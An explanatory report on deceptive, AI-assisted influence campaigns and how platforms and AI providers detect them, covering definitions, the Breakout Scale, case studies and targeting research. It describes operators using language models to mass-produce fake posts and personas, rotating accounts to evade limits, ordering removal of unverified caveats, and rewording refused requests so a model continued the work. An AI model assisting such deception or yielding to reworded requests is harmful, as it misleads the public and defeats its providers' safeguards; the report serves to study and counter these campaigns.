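# Deceptive AI Persuasion Campaigns That Recruit People Into Coordinated Action, and How Platforms Detect Them

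## What a deceptive mobilisation campaign is

A deceptive mobilisation campaign is organised messaging that hides who is behind it and tries to get real people to act together by posting, signing petitions, writing to officials, protesting or joining groups. Governments, political consultants and commercial firms have all run social media campaigns with hidden sponsors, and their operators now routinely use generative AI to write the messages and invent the people who appear to send them.

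Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a small example, a network that Meta removed from Facebook and Instagram. Operators in Iran ran 4 Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts through American and Canadian internet addresses. They posed as activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as Washington, San Diego and Atlanta. Through these personas (invented identities, each with a name, a picture and a history) they managed political meme accounts, posted about immigration, the Israel-Palestine conflict and the Republican party, and tagged real journalists and politicians to invite them to collaborate on content. Some of the material was AI-generated. About 79,400 accounts followed the network's Instagram accounts. This is only a rough indication of reach, because an account may not represent a separate person and followers may not read the posts. Meta gave no count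 of people who accepted the invitation or changed their minds. Large output is weak evidence that a campaign reached many people, and wide reach is weak evidence that it changed what they thought or did.

### The terms

An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway a public or its officials while hiding who is responsible. Some definitions are broader, such as Facebook's in 2021, which also included open propaganda by state media, according to the Columbia Journalism Review article *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* (2021). The narrower definition is more useful for distinguishing manipulation from advocacy, because readers who know a government is speaking can discount what it says.

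Coordinated inauthentic behaviour, or CIB, is Meta's term for networks of accounts that work together under false identities to mislead people. In *Removing Additional Inauthentic Activity from Facebook*, Gleicher and Rodriguez (2018) wrote of accounts or pages that mislead others about who they are and what they are doing. A later version of Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy added that the operators must primarily seek to manipulate public debate. The current version drops that condition but requires that false identities be central to the operation and that the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. The European Union's diplomatic service also uses the term in much the same sense in its annual threat report (EEAS, 2026).

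Astroturfing means making a sponsored campaign look like spontaneous support from ordinary people. The term comes from AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass, and plays on the word "grassroots".

Mobilisation means moving people from holding a view to taking an action, usually together with others. This report covers campaigns that do this deceptively. Mobilisation need not involve deceit, as when a union calls its members out on strike, and many influence operations mobilise nobody. Doppelganger, the most persistent Russian operation that Meta tracks, has since late 2024 mostly bought advertisements that show a few words over a picture, link to nothing and build no following.

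### Where organising ends and manipulation begins

Honest campaigns also choose their audiences, give supporters a script and ask them all to post on the same day. The communication researcher Shannon McGregor, quoted in CJR, calls this kind of coordination routine campaign practice. A campaign can also be one-sided without being deceptive. *Beyond Disinformation* (Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues, 2026) grades fourteen kinds of online activity by how likely each is to be "strategic misrepresentation", its term for deliberate and undisclosed distortion of what people see online. It grades a political campaign that stresses its achievements and leaves out a recent scandal as "unlikely" because the campaign, though selective and coordinated, is open about what it is.

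So the difference must lie in something concealed. One possibility is that the campaign misrepresents who is speaking. The Iranian network is a clear case because its students and designers did not exist. A harder case involves an American marketing firm whose clients included the conservative group Turning Point USA. According to CJR, the firm recruited teenagers to pose as unaffiliated voters and comment on various pages. The teenagers were real, and some may have agreed with everything they posted, but they were not unaffiliated. That is enough to mislead, because readers weigh a stranger's unprompted opinion differently from a paid one.

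Anonymity is not necessarily deceptive. François (2019), in *Actors, Behaviors, Content*, warned that a ban on anonymity would silence vulnerable people and do little to stop well-funded operators. Malkamäki and colleagues draw the line at pretending to be somebody else. By that standard, a dissident who posts without a name conceals an identity but misrepresents nothing. The same standard would count a dissident who invents a name, a job and a home town to stay out of prison as deceptive, though few people would call the result an influence operation.

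A second candidate is making support look larger than it is. François says deceptive techniques are meant to give a few actors the apparent impact of many. An Israel-based network for hire, which Meta also removed, used clusters of automated accounts to make its main accounts look popular. The automated accounts used AI to write relevant comments under the main accounts' posts.

The borderline case involves no fake accounts. João Guilherme Bastos dos Santos, in a collection of essays by Jackson, Smith and colleagues (2022) for the Carnegie Endowment, describes activists who send YouTube links to WhatsApp and Telegram groups and ask members to add views, likes and watch time. The viewers and clicks are real, but the total is misleading because other people (and YouTube's ranking system) may treat it as interest that arose independently. Petition drives are similar, except that everybody knows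 petitions have organisers.

Meta's rules show that this second mark is unsettled. Earlier versions of the general policy prohibited deception about the popularity of content, but the current version no longer lists it. Similar language remains in Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* standard for advertisers, which covers deception about popularity, and in its *Spam* policy, which prohibits deceptive content meant to artificially inflate viewership.

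The third candidate is action taken in people's names without their consent. The clearest example would be a letter to a regulator signed with the name of someone who never saw it. Using stolen accounts is similar. In June 2020 Twitter linked 23,750 accounts to a Chinese government operation and identified a further 150,000 hacked or stolen accounts in the same campaign, as Jacob Wallis recounts in the collection by Jackson and colleagues. The owner of a stolen account appears to be speaking if the thief keeps the owner's name and picture, but if the thief replaces them, this is again a case of a false speaker.

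Consent is less clear when people do act for themselves. Facebook's investigators found real users who had posted memes without knowing that an influence operation had made them. Those users chose to post the memes and meant what they posted. In most successful deceptive mobilisation, participants are similarly willing but misinformed about who is asking them to act.

No single one of these marks is necessary for a campaign to count as deceptive. Each involves a false belief that bears on the decision to join, whether about who is asking, how many others have joined, or whether those others ever agreed. A campaign with none of these marks can still do great harm. A leaked internal Facebook report on the "Stop the Steal" movement, which preceded the attack on the US Congress in January 2021, concluded that the company's focus on fake accounts had kept it from acting against real people. That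 is a serious criticism of Facebook's priorities, but it doesn't justify defining deception to include everyone who organises for a bad end, because a rule that broad would also catch ordinary protest.

### Actors, behaviour and content

François, who worked at the network-analysis firm Graphika, divided the evidence about a campaign into actors, behaviour and content. Actors are the people behind the campaign, and identifying them is similar to tracking hackers. Behaviour covers the techniques they use, such as bots, paid engagement and rooms full of people running false accounts. Content is the message itself, the only part every user can see, which is probably why legislators tend to start with it.

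A single campaign can fail on all three counts. In March 2019 Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines because, it said, the people behind them had coordinated and used fake accounts. Later analysis of the same material found hate speech and doctored photographs of politicians in wheelchairs. Pamment's *Crafting an EU Disinformation Framework* later added degree (how far the material travelled) and effect to the scheme. Malkamäki and colleagues added covertness, and gave coordination more weight than false content when judging whether a campaign is deliberate.

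Platforms say they act on a campaign's behaviour rather than its content. Gleicher (2019), then head of cybersecurity policy at Facebook, explained in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* that this is because most of what these campaigns post is not provably false and would be acceptable political speech from an authentic source. A filter for bad content would therefore miss most of the campaign and flag many sincere people who hold the same opinions. Judging behaviour also means a company does not have to rule on the opinions themselves.

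Gleicher wrote that Facebook acts on behaviour and not on who the actors are. But under the same policy, once a network's behaviour has broken the rules, how much else Facebook removes with it depends on who runs it, with the broadest penalties reserved for foreign and government operators. Behaviour also doesn't always reveal a motive. Gleicher acknowledged in *Inauthentic Behavior Report* that people who want only advertising income use heated political topics as bait, and that their networks look like political operations at first glance. Outsiders can rarely check a platform's judgement, because the platform holds most of the data. François thought that removing political speech during elections called for much more scrutiny than the companies' spam-fighting methods had ever received.

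### The Breakout Scale

Most campaigns reach few people, so investigators need a way to describe how far a given one has spread. *The Breakout Scale*, by Ben Nimmo (Brookings Institution, 2020), proposes six categories. They are based on how many platforms carry the material, how many separate communities see it, and who repeats it, all of which an investigator can observe while the operation is still running. A community is a group of like-minded people with a common source of news, such as a Facebook group or the readers of a local paper. The examples below come from Nimmo's later essay in the collection by Jackson and colleagues.

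| Category | How far the operation has spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Twitter bots that repost one another while no one else reposts them |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums, usually to no response |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese network, in late 2020, when influencers in several countries began to share its posts |
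| 4 | Mainstream media report the material uncritically | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that embedded two tweets from Russian troll accounts |
| 5 | Celebrities or leading politicians repeat it | Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the UK opposition, presenting trade documents that Secondary Infektion had leaked |
| 6 | It causes, or credibly threatens, a direct effect on events, law or diplomacy | Pakistan summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event that the Indian Chronicles operation had staged |

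The original paper also put any operation that calls for violence in Category 6.

A long operation can move up and down the scale. Spamouflage mostly stayed at Category 2, but one of its videos jumped to Category 5 when Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted it to 1.7 million followers. Nimmo says the scale measures potential impact, because people have to see a message to respond to it but may not respond even if they do.

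The top category is an awkward fit for mobilisation because it measures consequence, while the first five measure spread. Nimmo's example of a credible risk is an operation that calls two hostile groups to protest at the same place and time. This could be done through two small Facebook groups without a journalist or celebrity noticing, so a low score for spread doesn't rule out action on the street. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes the related objection that the scale suits operations designed to go viral and undercounts those that use AI personas to build relationships and settle into a community. The paper cites an operation that the AI company Anthropic disrupted in 2025, in which fake personas promoted political narratives for paying clients.

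### From troll farm to language model

The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, paid staff to run false accounts well before the 2016 American election made it famous. In September 2014 its Twitter accounts spread news of an invented toxic chemical leak in Louisiana, with fake videos, a website and an instruction to take shelter. By 2016 it was running Facebook groups on causes such as Black Lives Matter, which real supporters filled with sincere posts, and calling street rallies that real people attended.

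Platforms were slow to treat this as a security problem. François dates the first detailed acknowledgement by a large platform to a Facebook paper of April 2017, and the CIB policy followed in 2018. Between 2017 and May 2021, Facebook counted more than 150 such campaigns. It also reported that campaigns were becoming smaller and more targeted, and that there was a growing trade in influence operations for hire.

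The first public report of language models in these campaigns was OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024). OpenAI had cut off five operations, two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel. They had used its models to write comments and articles, translate, invent names and biographies for accounts, and debug code. All five mixed AI text with older material, and some wrote replies to their own posts. None was rated above Category 2.

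Use of AI then grew quickly. EEAS found it in 147 of the 540 foreign manipulation incidents it recorded in 2025, or 27%, up from 41 incidents the year before. In August 2026 Meta reported that every CIB network in its half-yearly report had used generative AI in some form. The two figures cannot be compared directly, because EEAS counts incidents while Meta counts whole networks, and one AI-made profile picture is enough for Meta to include a network. Both show that AI use has become common, but not that it attracts an audience. One Russian network in Meta's report gave its invented analysts matching AI photographs, videos and research papers, spent about $6,400 on advertisements, and ended with some 200 followers on Facebook and 200 on Instagram.

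A campaign of this kind has four stages. In production, the operators write the messages and build the personas. In targeting, they choose who will see which message. In recruitment, they try to turn that audience into participants. Detection can come at any point, and may come from the platforms, outside researchers or AI providers (companies that run language models and can see how customers use them). Meta says it typically blocks Doppelganger's advertisements before anyone sees them, but the Iranian network had tens of thousands of followers by the time Meta removed it.

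## How AI writes the messages and runs the accounts

The most detailed accounts of how campaigns are produced come from AI providers, because they can notice a campaign while operators are still planning and drafting, whereas social platforms usually notice it once its posts are circulating. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used the company's Claude models. Anthropic picked its most notable and novel cases, so they are not a sample of ordinary misuse, and the company cannot track the material once operators publish it. In several of the nine, Claude took over one job in a process that people had already designed and continued to edit.

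### Standing instructions

By default, a language model begins each session without any information from the last one. Operators get around this with files of standing instructions that their software loads each time. The files include the campaign's political line, approved sources and rules for managing accounts. Anthropic found operators reusing some of these files almost word for word across hundreds of sessions.

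One operator, whom Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, gave Claude a persona called "Deadshot" and a master file that said its mission was to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood worldwide. That campaign also ran about 300 inauthentic influencer accounts. Another operation, linked to the exiled opposition group People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, used a shared AI agent, a program in which a language model plans and carries out a series of steps by itself. Each workspace had its own long-term memory files, and the agent could keep producing material without a person directing every session. People who shared such a setup could keep their messages consistent without coordinating or even knowing one another.

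Human work therefore moves to the start and end of the process. People write the doctrine, and in the Iranian exile operation correctors passed the output to managers before a committee approved it. In the Central African Republic these roles were partly reversed, with AI helping to supervise people. A Russian-speaking operator there used Claude to draft employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, score articles by a local radio station's staff, and recommend which employees to dismiss.

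### Personas

Campaigns that pose as crowds or newspapers need invented people. According to Meta, profile pictures are the oldest and still the most common use of AI to create them, but the company now routinely finds text, pictures and video that all portray the same nonexistent person. It found such personas in a network that tried to help a party in Armenia's June 2026 parliamentary election, which it attributed to ANO Dialog, an organisation founded by the Moscow city government. One persona was a 25-year-old who supposedly divided her time between Berlin and Yerevan and promised honest opinions about Armenia. The characters in the videos matched their profile photographs, which previously would have taken a lot of manual work. About 9,600 accounts followed the network's Facebook pages, and about 10,400 followed its Instagram accounts.

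Campaigns invent professionals as well as ordinary citizens. In October 2026, OpenAI shut down a Russian and an Iranian operation that had used ChatGPT to promote fake journalist personas and run a fake think tank, according to Al-Monitor's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

Operators don't always create the accounts their personas use. Meta believes that a network aimed at France and several African countries bought some of its profiles from account farms, businesses that create accounts in bulk for sale. An Istanbul technology company, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, used Claude to build a platform for this work, aimed mainly at Malaysia. Anthropic found that the platform managed about a thousand fake accounts on X, alongside a fake news site and tools for profiling voters. Its dashboard let users set how many artificial views each target should receive, and one request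 was for a million views on the Malaysian prime minister's account. The dashboard recorded figures in the millions for one official, but Anthropic could not verify them. They came from the seller's own software, and the seller had an obvious reason to display large numbers.

### Posts in batches

Fifty accounts that post the same sentence are easy to detect, but a language model can, with little effort, turn one message into fifty that differ in wording and tone. Anthropic found a single Kenyan operator using Claude this way, requesting posts in batches of exactly 50 and asking for them to read like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. Many of the posts praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a planned rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition coalition was breaking apart ahead of the 2027 general election.

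The operator chose the topic, talking points and hashtags before using Claude, and often supplied draft posts. Claude reworded them and kept them to the required length. In several sessions it also formatted the batch so the user could copy it all at once, which suggests that people still did the posting. The operator used the same template to promote Kenyan shops, turning an advertisement into a series of tweets that looked unprompted. Anthropic found no evidence of government involvement and thought the operation fitted a familiar local practice in which agencies pay influencers to promote a message.

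Anthropic put the Kenyan operation in Category 1, the lowest on the Breakout Scale, because it stayed among its own accounts and some local influencers on one platform. Anthropic also concluded that the operation had failed to reach or influence any real people. A company without access to the platform's data can't easily support that claim, particularly as the influencers were presumably real people with followers.

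### Invented newsrooms

Among Anthropic's cases, LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France, produced the most content. It ran about 70 fake news sites, 70 matching X accounts and more than 250 other X accounts that commented on the articles. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, an average of roughly 127 per site.

The operators gave Claude articles by legitimate reporters, and it rewrote them with a political slant suited to a particular country and readership. Sometimes it slanted the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. In other cases Claude added a political angle to a story that had none, or the operators moved a story to an unrelated region without its original context. Claude also wrote some articles from scratch. The operators asked for the same output format every time, so software could place the articles on a website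 without anyone laying out the page. The sites credited the articles to journalists who did not exist, and the commenting accounts, many with AI-generated photographs, then spread the links.

People had to decide which side each article should take. The network had no ideology of its own, and Anthropic concluded that it took whatever positions its customers paid for. Anthropic suspected that customers with an interest in the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda were paying, but could not identify them. On 11 September 2025 the sites published almost identical articles about that conflict within three minutes of each other, with the tone adjusted for each region. Anthropic describes a heavy focus on Congo, although the 318 articles it counted on the subject are less than 4% of the total. The focus is clearer on X, where most of the fake personas that followed the network's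 accounts in the first weeks had ties to Congo.

Most of the articles drew little visible engagement, and Anthropic rated the network Category 2. Meta found a network using a similar method on the other side of the war in Ukraine. That network, which Meta linked to a Ukrainian living in Bulgaria, used language models to write original articles for invented local news sites, mixed in pro-Ukrainian material, and gave its fictitious reporters Facebook profiles. About 500 accounts followed the network on Instagram.

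Operators who already had an outlet did better. Anthropic found a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, part of Russia's state media, using Claude to turn Romanian and Moldovan news into Russian articles, which ran on Sputnik's Telegram channel and the RIA Novosti news agency. The radio station in the Central African Republic broadcast its material daily, and Anthropic put that operation in Category 4. In one of the Russian state-media cases, Claude had marked some claims as unverified, and the operator told it to remove the caveats and present everything as confirmed. The operator chose to deceive, and already had an audience that state broadcasters had built over years without AI.

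### Automated comments

The Israeli network for hire that Meta removed was built to make new accounts with no audience look as if they had one. Its operators created pages and Instagram accounts that posed as local news sources, religious organisations and political activists. They surrounded these with clusters of cheaper automated accounts, an arrangement they called "Mother-Child". Software requested comments suited to the main accounts' posts directly from an AI platform and published them in bulk. The comments were meant to make the social platform's ranking system show the posts to more people.

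Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts, 4 pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts. About 32,500 accounts followed the pages and 248,000 followed the Instagram accounts, though the operators had spent only about $100 on advertising. No other network in the same report had nearly as many Instagram followers. But Meta didn't say how many of the followers were real people, and some may well have been fake, since the network's business was faking popularity.

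The commenting needed little human attention once it was running, but the rest of the campaign needed more. The operators chose a different message for each country: anti-immigrant and anti-Muslim material in France, Britain and Australia, attacks on the government in Iran and Angola, and party politics in Togo and Gabon. Before the French municipal elections of 2026, they created new brands to criticise particular candidates. Meta believes several separate clients were paying for the campaign.

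### Scheduled publication

The most automated of the documented cases was among the smallest. One person in Gaibandha, a rural district of Bangladesh, wrote a program that requested fabricated news from Claude in fixed sets of 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 descriptions for an image generator. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image descriptions, or about a hundred runs' worth. The operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid limits and detection.

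The text then passed through fixed cloud folders and was turned into audio and video, and a second program queued the videos on YouTube weeks ahead. The operator said the material was meant for a continuous cycle of livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, aimed at rural supporters of the Awami League, the party that lost power in the 2024 uprising. The stories accused the party's opponents of being foreign agents and of planning Taliban-style rule. The operator chose the party, the enemies, the audience and the level of language, after which the system ran with little supervision. The operator also noted privately that "no one knows the news is fake". Anthropic found no proof that the party had directed or paid for the operation.

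Anthropic rated this operation Category 3, above the French network, because matching videos appeared on several channels across three platforms, but it found no evidence of an audience beyond those channels. Because the scale counts platforms and communities, one person using two programs can now easily reach this rating.

### AI swarms

In all these cases, a person or a fixed program told the accounts what to do. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a policy article in *Science*, describes a more independent kind of system. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that need minimal human oversight, can work across several platforms, keep lasting identities and memories, coordinate towards shared objectives while varying their tone and content, and adapt in real time to engagement, platform signals and people's replies.

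Operators of older fake-account networks scheduled posts by hand or wrote rigid scripts, and the accounts repeated the same content until a ranking system picked it up. AI agents in a swarm could each say something different, remember earlier conversations and drop whatever was not working. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that a single operator could run thousands of personas, and that a swarm with enough feedback might run millions of small tests of its wording and immediately spread the versions that worked best. They also suggest that swarms could work at the edges of social networks, where mobilisation often begins, and could stay in a community long enough to change how its members talk.

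These are forecasts, mostly worded with "could" and "may". The article calls the ways it describes swarms harming democracy "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms rank posts and what platforms earn from engagement. It treats more modest developments as already documented: deepfakes and fabricated news outlets in the 2024 elections in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and pro-Kremlin websites apparently built to be read by the software that collects training data for language models. It also expects swarms to escape detectors that look for accounts behaving too much alike, but that prediction doesn't show that anyone has built a swarm.

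### Accounts run by agents

The closest thing to an observed swarm comes from one newspaper investigation. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), published in *The New York Times* on 18 September, reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had built agents from Chinese AI models that anyone can download and modify. Hundreds of these agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok by themselves and filled them with political posts. The sources were security researchers and American officials who were not authorised to speak publicly, and they called the campaigns crude. Many outlets republished or summarised the article, but this does not independently confirm its findings. The evidence also differs a good deal between the campaigns.

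The Iranian case is the weakest. A syndicated version, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), describes fake accounts that are probably the Iranian meme network Meta removed, because their disguises, tactics and following of nearly 80,000 closely match. That network had 35 accounts, and Meta said its operators used AI for some of the content but did not mention agents. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) judged the tactics not especially novel. A Meta spokesperson told Axios that the campaign's reach was "moderate" and that all its attempts to arrange collaborations with public figures or news outlets had failed. Running 35 accounts does not require hundreds of agents, though the officials may have known about more accounts or seen how the operators worked.

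One of the two Israeli campaigns is much better established, because both its operator and a platform have confirmed that the accounts existed. IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm founded by former employees of the spyware company NSO Group, ran it. Its agents created thousands of accounts, which answered posts and comments about Israel's national elections and published material both for and against Benjamin Netanyahu. *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026), a summary of the *Times* investigation, adds that the agents ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. IntelEye's co-founder, Maor Sellek, said the campaign was a safety experiment to see how poorly protected models could be abused, and admitted that the firm should have told the platforms. Meta confirmed that it had found and removed most of the accounts. Posting on both sides is consistent with a test, but it would also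 suit someone who wanted to inflame the argument. Little is public about the Chinese campaign beyond the officials' statement that the state was behind it.

In August 2026 Meta wrote that it had not yet seen hostile groups use agents on a large scale. Its findings came mainly from the first half of the year, and IntelEye's campaign ran over the summer, so the two don't conflict. The table lists the five properties of a swarm with the closest documented example of each.

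| Property of a swarm | Closest documented case | How it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting identities and memory | Anthropic found long-term memory files in the Iranian exile operation | The files belonged to workspaces, and Anthropic does not describe one for each account |
| Shared goal, varied content | The French network adjusted one story for many regions within minutes | One operator controlled the sites centrally |
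| Real-time adaptation | IntelEye's accounts answered other users' posts and comments | No published evidence that they changed tactics according to results |
| Little human oversight | The Bangladeshi programs, and the agents in the *Times* investigation that opened their own accounts | A person fixed the Bangladeshi format in advance, and the *Times* relied largely on unnamed sources |
| Several platforms | IntelEye's accounts on four platforms | Does not fall short |

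Real-time learning is the most important gap because it would let a campaign improve without its operators. The table may also understate what exists. Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution researcher quoted in *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps*, pointed out that people can run downloadable models on their own hardware, where no company can shut them down. AI providers such as Anthropic can't monitor those sessions either, so they would have no record of a campaign run this way.

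### Volume against quality

The European Union reported that AI was used in 27% of incidents recorded in 2025. That figure is probably too low, because analysts can count AI only where they recognise it, and well-edited text leaves few traces. It also doesn't show how much of the work AI did in each incident.

Researchers disagree about how much AI has helped the operators. *Cheap Tricks*, a Graphika study by Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025), examined seven well-documented operations, among others, and found that speed and scale had risen while quality stayed low. CopyCop, a Russian operation, set up more than 200 websites in 2025, but some of its articles still contained the instructions given to the AI. Falsos Amigos, a network that is probably Chinese, republished summaries of Chinese state television reports in several languages and hid their origin, but left the broadcaster's logo on some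 of the pictures. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy concluded that earlier expectations of sophisticated AI campaigns were largely overstated and that organic reach remained limited.

Nine months later, Meta described more capable use of AI. It reported that several networks were experimenting with automated production and distribution, and that video generation had reached "operational maturity" among both state-linked and commercial operators. The two assessments differ partly because video models improved quickly over those months, and partly because they mean different things by quality. Meta was impressed that an invented person could look the same in every photograph and video, but that person's messages could still be dull or clumsy. Meta added that forensic analysis could still identify most of the AI video it reviewed, though people scrolling through a feed don't do such analysis.

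The Graphika evidence also has a selection bias. Campaigns that leave their instructions in an article are easier to find, so a collection of exposed campaigns will contain too many careless ones. This weakens the claim that AI content is generally poor, although the low engagement of the exposed campaigns is documented.

The claim about volume is open to question too. Two Six Technologies' *More sophistication less slop* tracked inauthentic Russian and Chinese accounts on X and found that they halved their posting between 2024 and 2026. The number of active accounts fluctuated between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country without a major increase. The company, a contractor that sells its full findings on request, infers that these operators probably use AI to improve their posts and are not widely adopting agents. That explanation is a guess, since stricter enforcement by X or a move to other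 platforms would produce the same decline.

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of these difficulties by making its comparison within a single operation, a propaganda site with ties to Russia that had adopted generative AI. Schroeder and colleagues cite the study as evidence that such tools can expand output without a loss of credibility. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, and regards their effect on public opinion as the open question.

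## How messages are aimed at particular people

A network can post the same message to everyone or tailor it to different readers. Microtargeting means choosing or writing a message for a small group or one person using data about them. Political parties and advertisers do this openly, and a covert campaign follows the same steps. It gathers data, sorts people into groups or profiles them individually, matches messages to them, then tests the results and adjusts.

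### From data to message

Much of the data comes from ordinary records. *The Complexities of AI for Social Good* (2026) describes a Dutch foundation, hired by more than 70 political parties, that combined poll results with municipal data to work out where supporters and possible supporters lived. A campaign that targets groups needs only statistics like these, such as the religious make-up of a postcode. To target individuals, it needs a record for each person and a way to reach them, such as a home address or phone number. Some records are far more intrusive. Anthropic found profiles of individual Iranians that included their arrest histories.

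Psychological profiles usually have to be inferred. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) lists data that software can already use to estimate someone's personality, including Facebook likes, the wording of posts, profile pictures, card spending and phone sensor data. Until recently, a person still had to write the message that suited each profile.

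Campaigns can match messages to people in three ways. They can write a handful of fixed messages, test them, and show each group whichever did best. They can give a language model a profile and have it write a new message. They can also have the model adapt during a conversation to what the person has just said, which may not require a profile.

The message then has to reach the right person. Advertising tools let a campaign pick its audience, but a public post goes to whoever the platform's ranking system shows it to. So a network of fake accounts may have a detailed profile of a voter but no reliable way to reach them. This also makes messages harder to test, because an operator learns little from the reactions of people outside the intended audience.

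### The platform aimed at Malaysia

BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul company, used Claude to build a platform for managing about a thousand fake X accounts. The platform also had the most ambitious targeting system among Anthropic's cases. The company loaded it with census results, electoral data and millions of voter records, and it profiled voters in each of Malaysia's 222 parliamentary constituencies. The profiles concentrated on race, religion and royalty, three of the most sensitive subjects in Malaysian politics. The company presented the platform as a tool for countering disinformation, but its own documents advertised a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem", and it sold access as a service.

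The rest of the platform produced content and the accounts to post it. The operators warmed up new accounts so they would look established before use. They copied real Malaysian reporting, had Claude rewrite it several times, and published it under invented bylines on Malaysia Pulse, a fake news site registered in May 2026. The site also carried articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets, including Sputnik and Xinhua, with the original source removed. The operators also produced dossiers of false allegations against an opposition politician and several civil-society organisations. Claude looked for evidence to support the allegations and found none. It refused some of the work, once after identifying a dossier as material for political defamation, but the operators reworded their requests in milder terms and continued building the platform.

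Anthropic did not name a client. One request supported the sitting prime minister, and the company sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success, but these facts do not establish who was paying.

The figure of about a thousand accounts comes from Anthropic's description of the network, but the counts of likes and views come from the operator's unverified dashboard. The million views for the prime minister's account is the number ordered, and there is no evidence that the company delivered them. Even if the dashboard figures were accurate, they would be weak evidence about targeting, because they recorded the engagement that the fake accounts produced for whomever they were promoting, not how voters in any constituency reacted.

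Anthropic rated the operation Category 2 on the Breakout Scale and found no evidence that it had reached real communities. Its report includes no example of a message written for one constituency. The company behind the operation had assembled the means to target voters, but it is unclear how much the profiles shaped what anyone read.

### How much targeting can add

Detailed data is useful for matching only if it changes which message a person should get. Let e(i, m) stand for the effect of message m on person i, compared with seeing no message. The most that matching can add is then:

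Gain = average over people of [the largest e(i, m) for that person] − the largest, over messages, of [the average of e(i, m) over everyone]

The gain from targeting is the average effect when each person gets the message that works best on them, minus the average effect when everyone gets the single message that works best overall. The gain cannot be negative, because a campaign that knows each person's best message could still send everyone the same one. It is zero when the same message is best for everyone.

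Suppose half of an electorate rents and half owns a home, and a campaign has two messages, A and B. The table shows how many percentage points each message shifts opinion on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Situation | Message | Effect on renters | Effect on homeowners | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups respond differently | A | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Groups respond differently | B | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Groups respond alike | A | 6 | 4 | 5 |
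| Groups respond alike | B | 3 | 1 | 2 |

When the groups respond differently, the campaign does best by sending A to renters and B to homeowners. The average effect is then (6 + 5) ÷ 2 = 5.5 points, which is 1.5 points more than the 4 it would get by sending A to everyone. When the groups respond alike, A is better for both, so the average is 5 points with or without targeting. Renters are still easier to influence, but this does not help the campaign choose a message.

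Real audiences may be closer to the case where targeting adds nothing. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, cite a body of research in which persuasive political messages affected people of different backgrounds in broadly similar ways. By contrast, *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) argues that studies of average effects overlook differences between groups, and points to a large field experiment that found mobilisation in particular subgroups but none on average. Both can be true, and if only some people respond to a message, a campaign can save money by contacting only them. The formula omits this saving because it assumes that everyone gets a message.

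It also assumes that the campaign knows each person's best message. If the campaign in the example sends the wrong message to a share w of each group, its average effect falls to 5.5 − 4w. When w is above 37.5%, sending A to everyone would work better.

### Experiments with single messages

One study of conventional advertising comes close to measuring how much targeting adds to persuasion. In *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues first tested a set of ads to learn which worked best on whom. They then showed new participants the ad predicted to work best on someone like them, the best single ad overall, or a random ad. Targeting on one attribute, such as party, was 70% more persuasive than the best single ad, according to MIT News. Targeting on more attributes brought no further benefit. The advantage varied widely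 between the two policies tested and was smaller in a second experiment.

Language models made it possible to write new messages for particular kinds of people. Matz and colleagues had versions of ChatGPT write advertisements and political appeals for people with particular personality traits or moral values, and tested them on 1,788 people in seven sub-studies. Of 33 effects, 20 were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them. But most of these tests measured whether, for example, extraverts preferred an ad written for extraverts, without comparing it with a good generic ad.

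Their last study did make that comparison, with 297 people whose personalities the researchers already knew. Those who first saw a personalised ad for a weekend in Rome rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than others rated a generic ad, and said they would pay $117 more for the trip. A similar test with Nike shoes found no significant difference.

In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) found that people rated political ads as slightly but consistently more persuasive when the ads matched their personality. They calculated that for every 100,000 people who saw such ads, a perfect match would persuade 2,490 more than a typical mismatch. However, they measured persuasion by asking people to rate how persuasive an ad seemed on a five-point scale. A high rating does not necessarily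 mean that an ad changed someone's mind, let alone their vote, so the study's comparison with close elections goes beyond its data.

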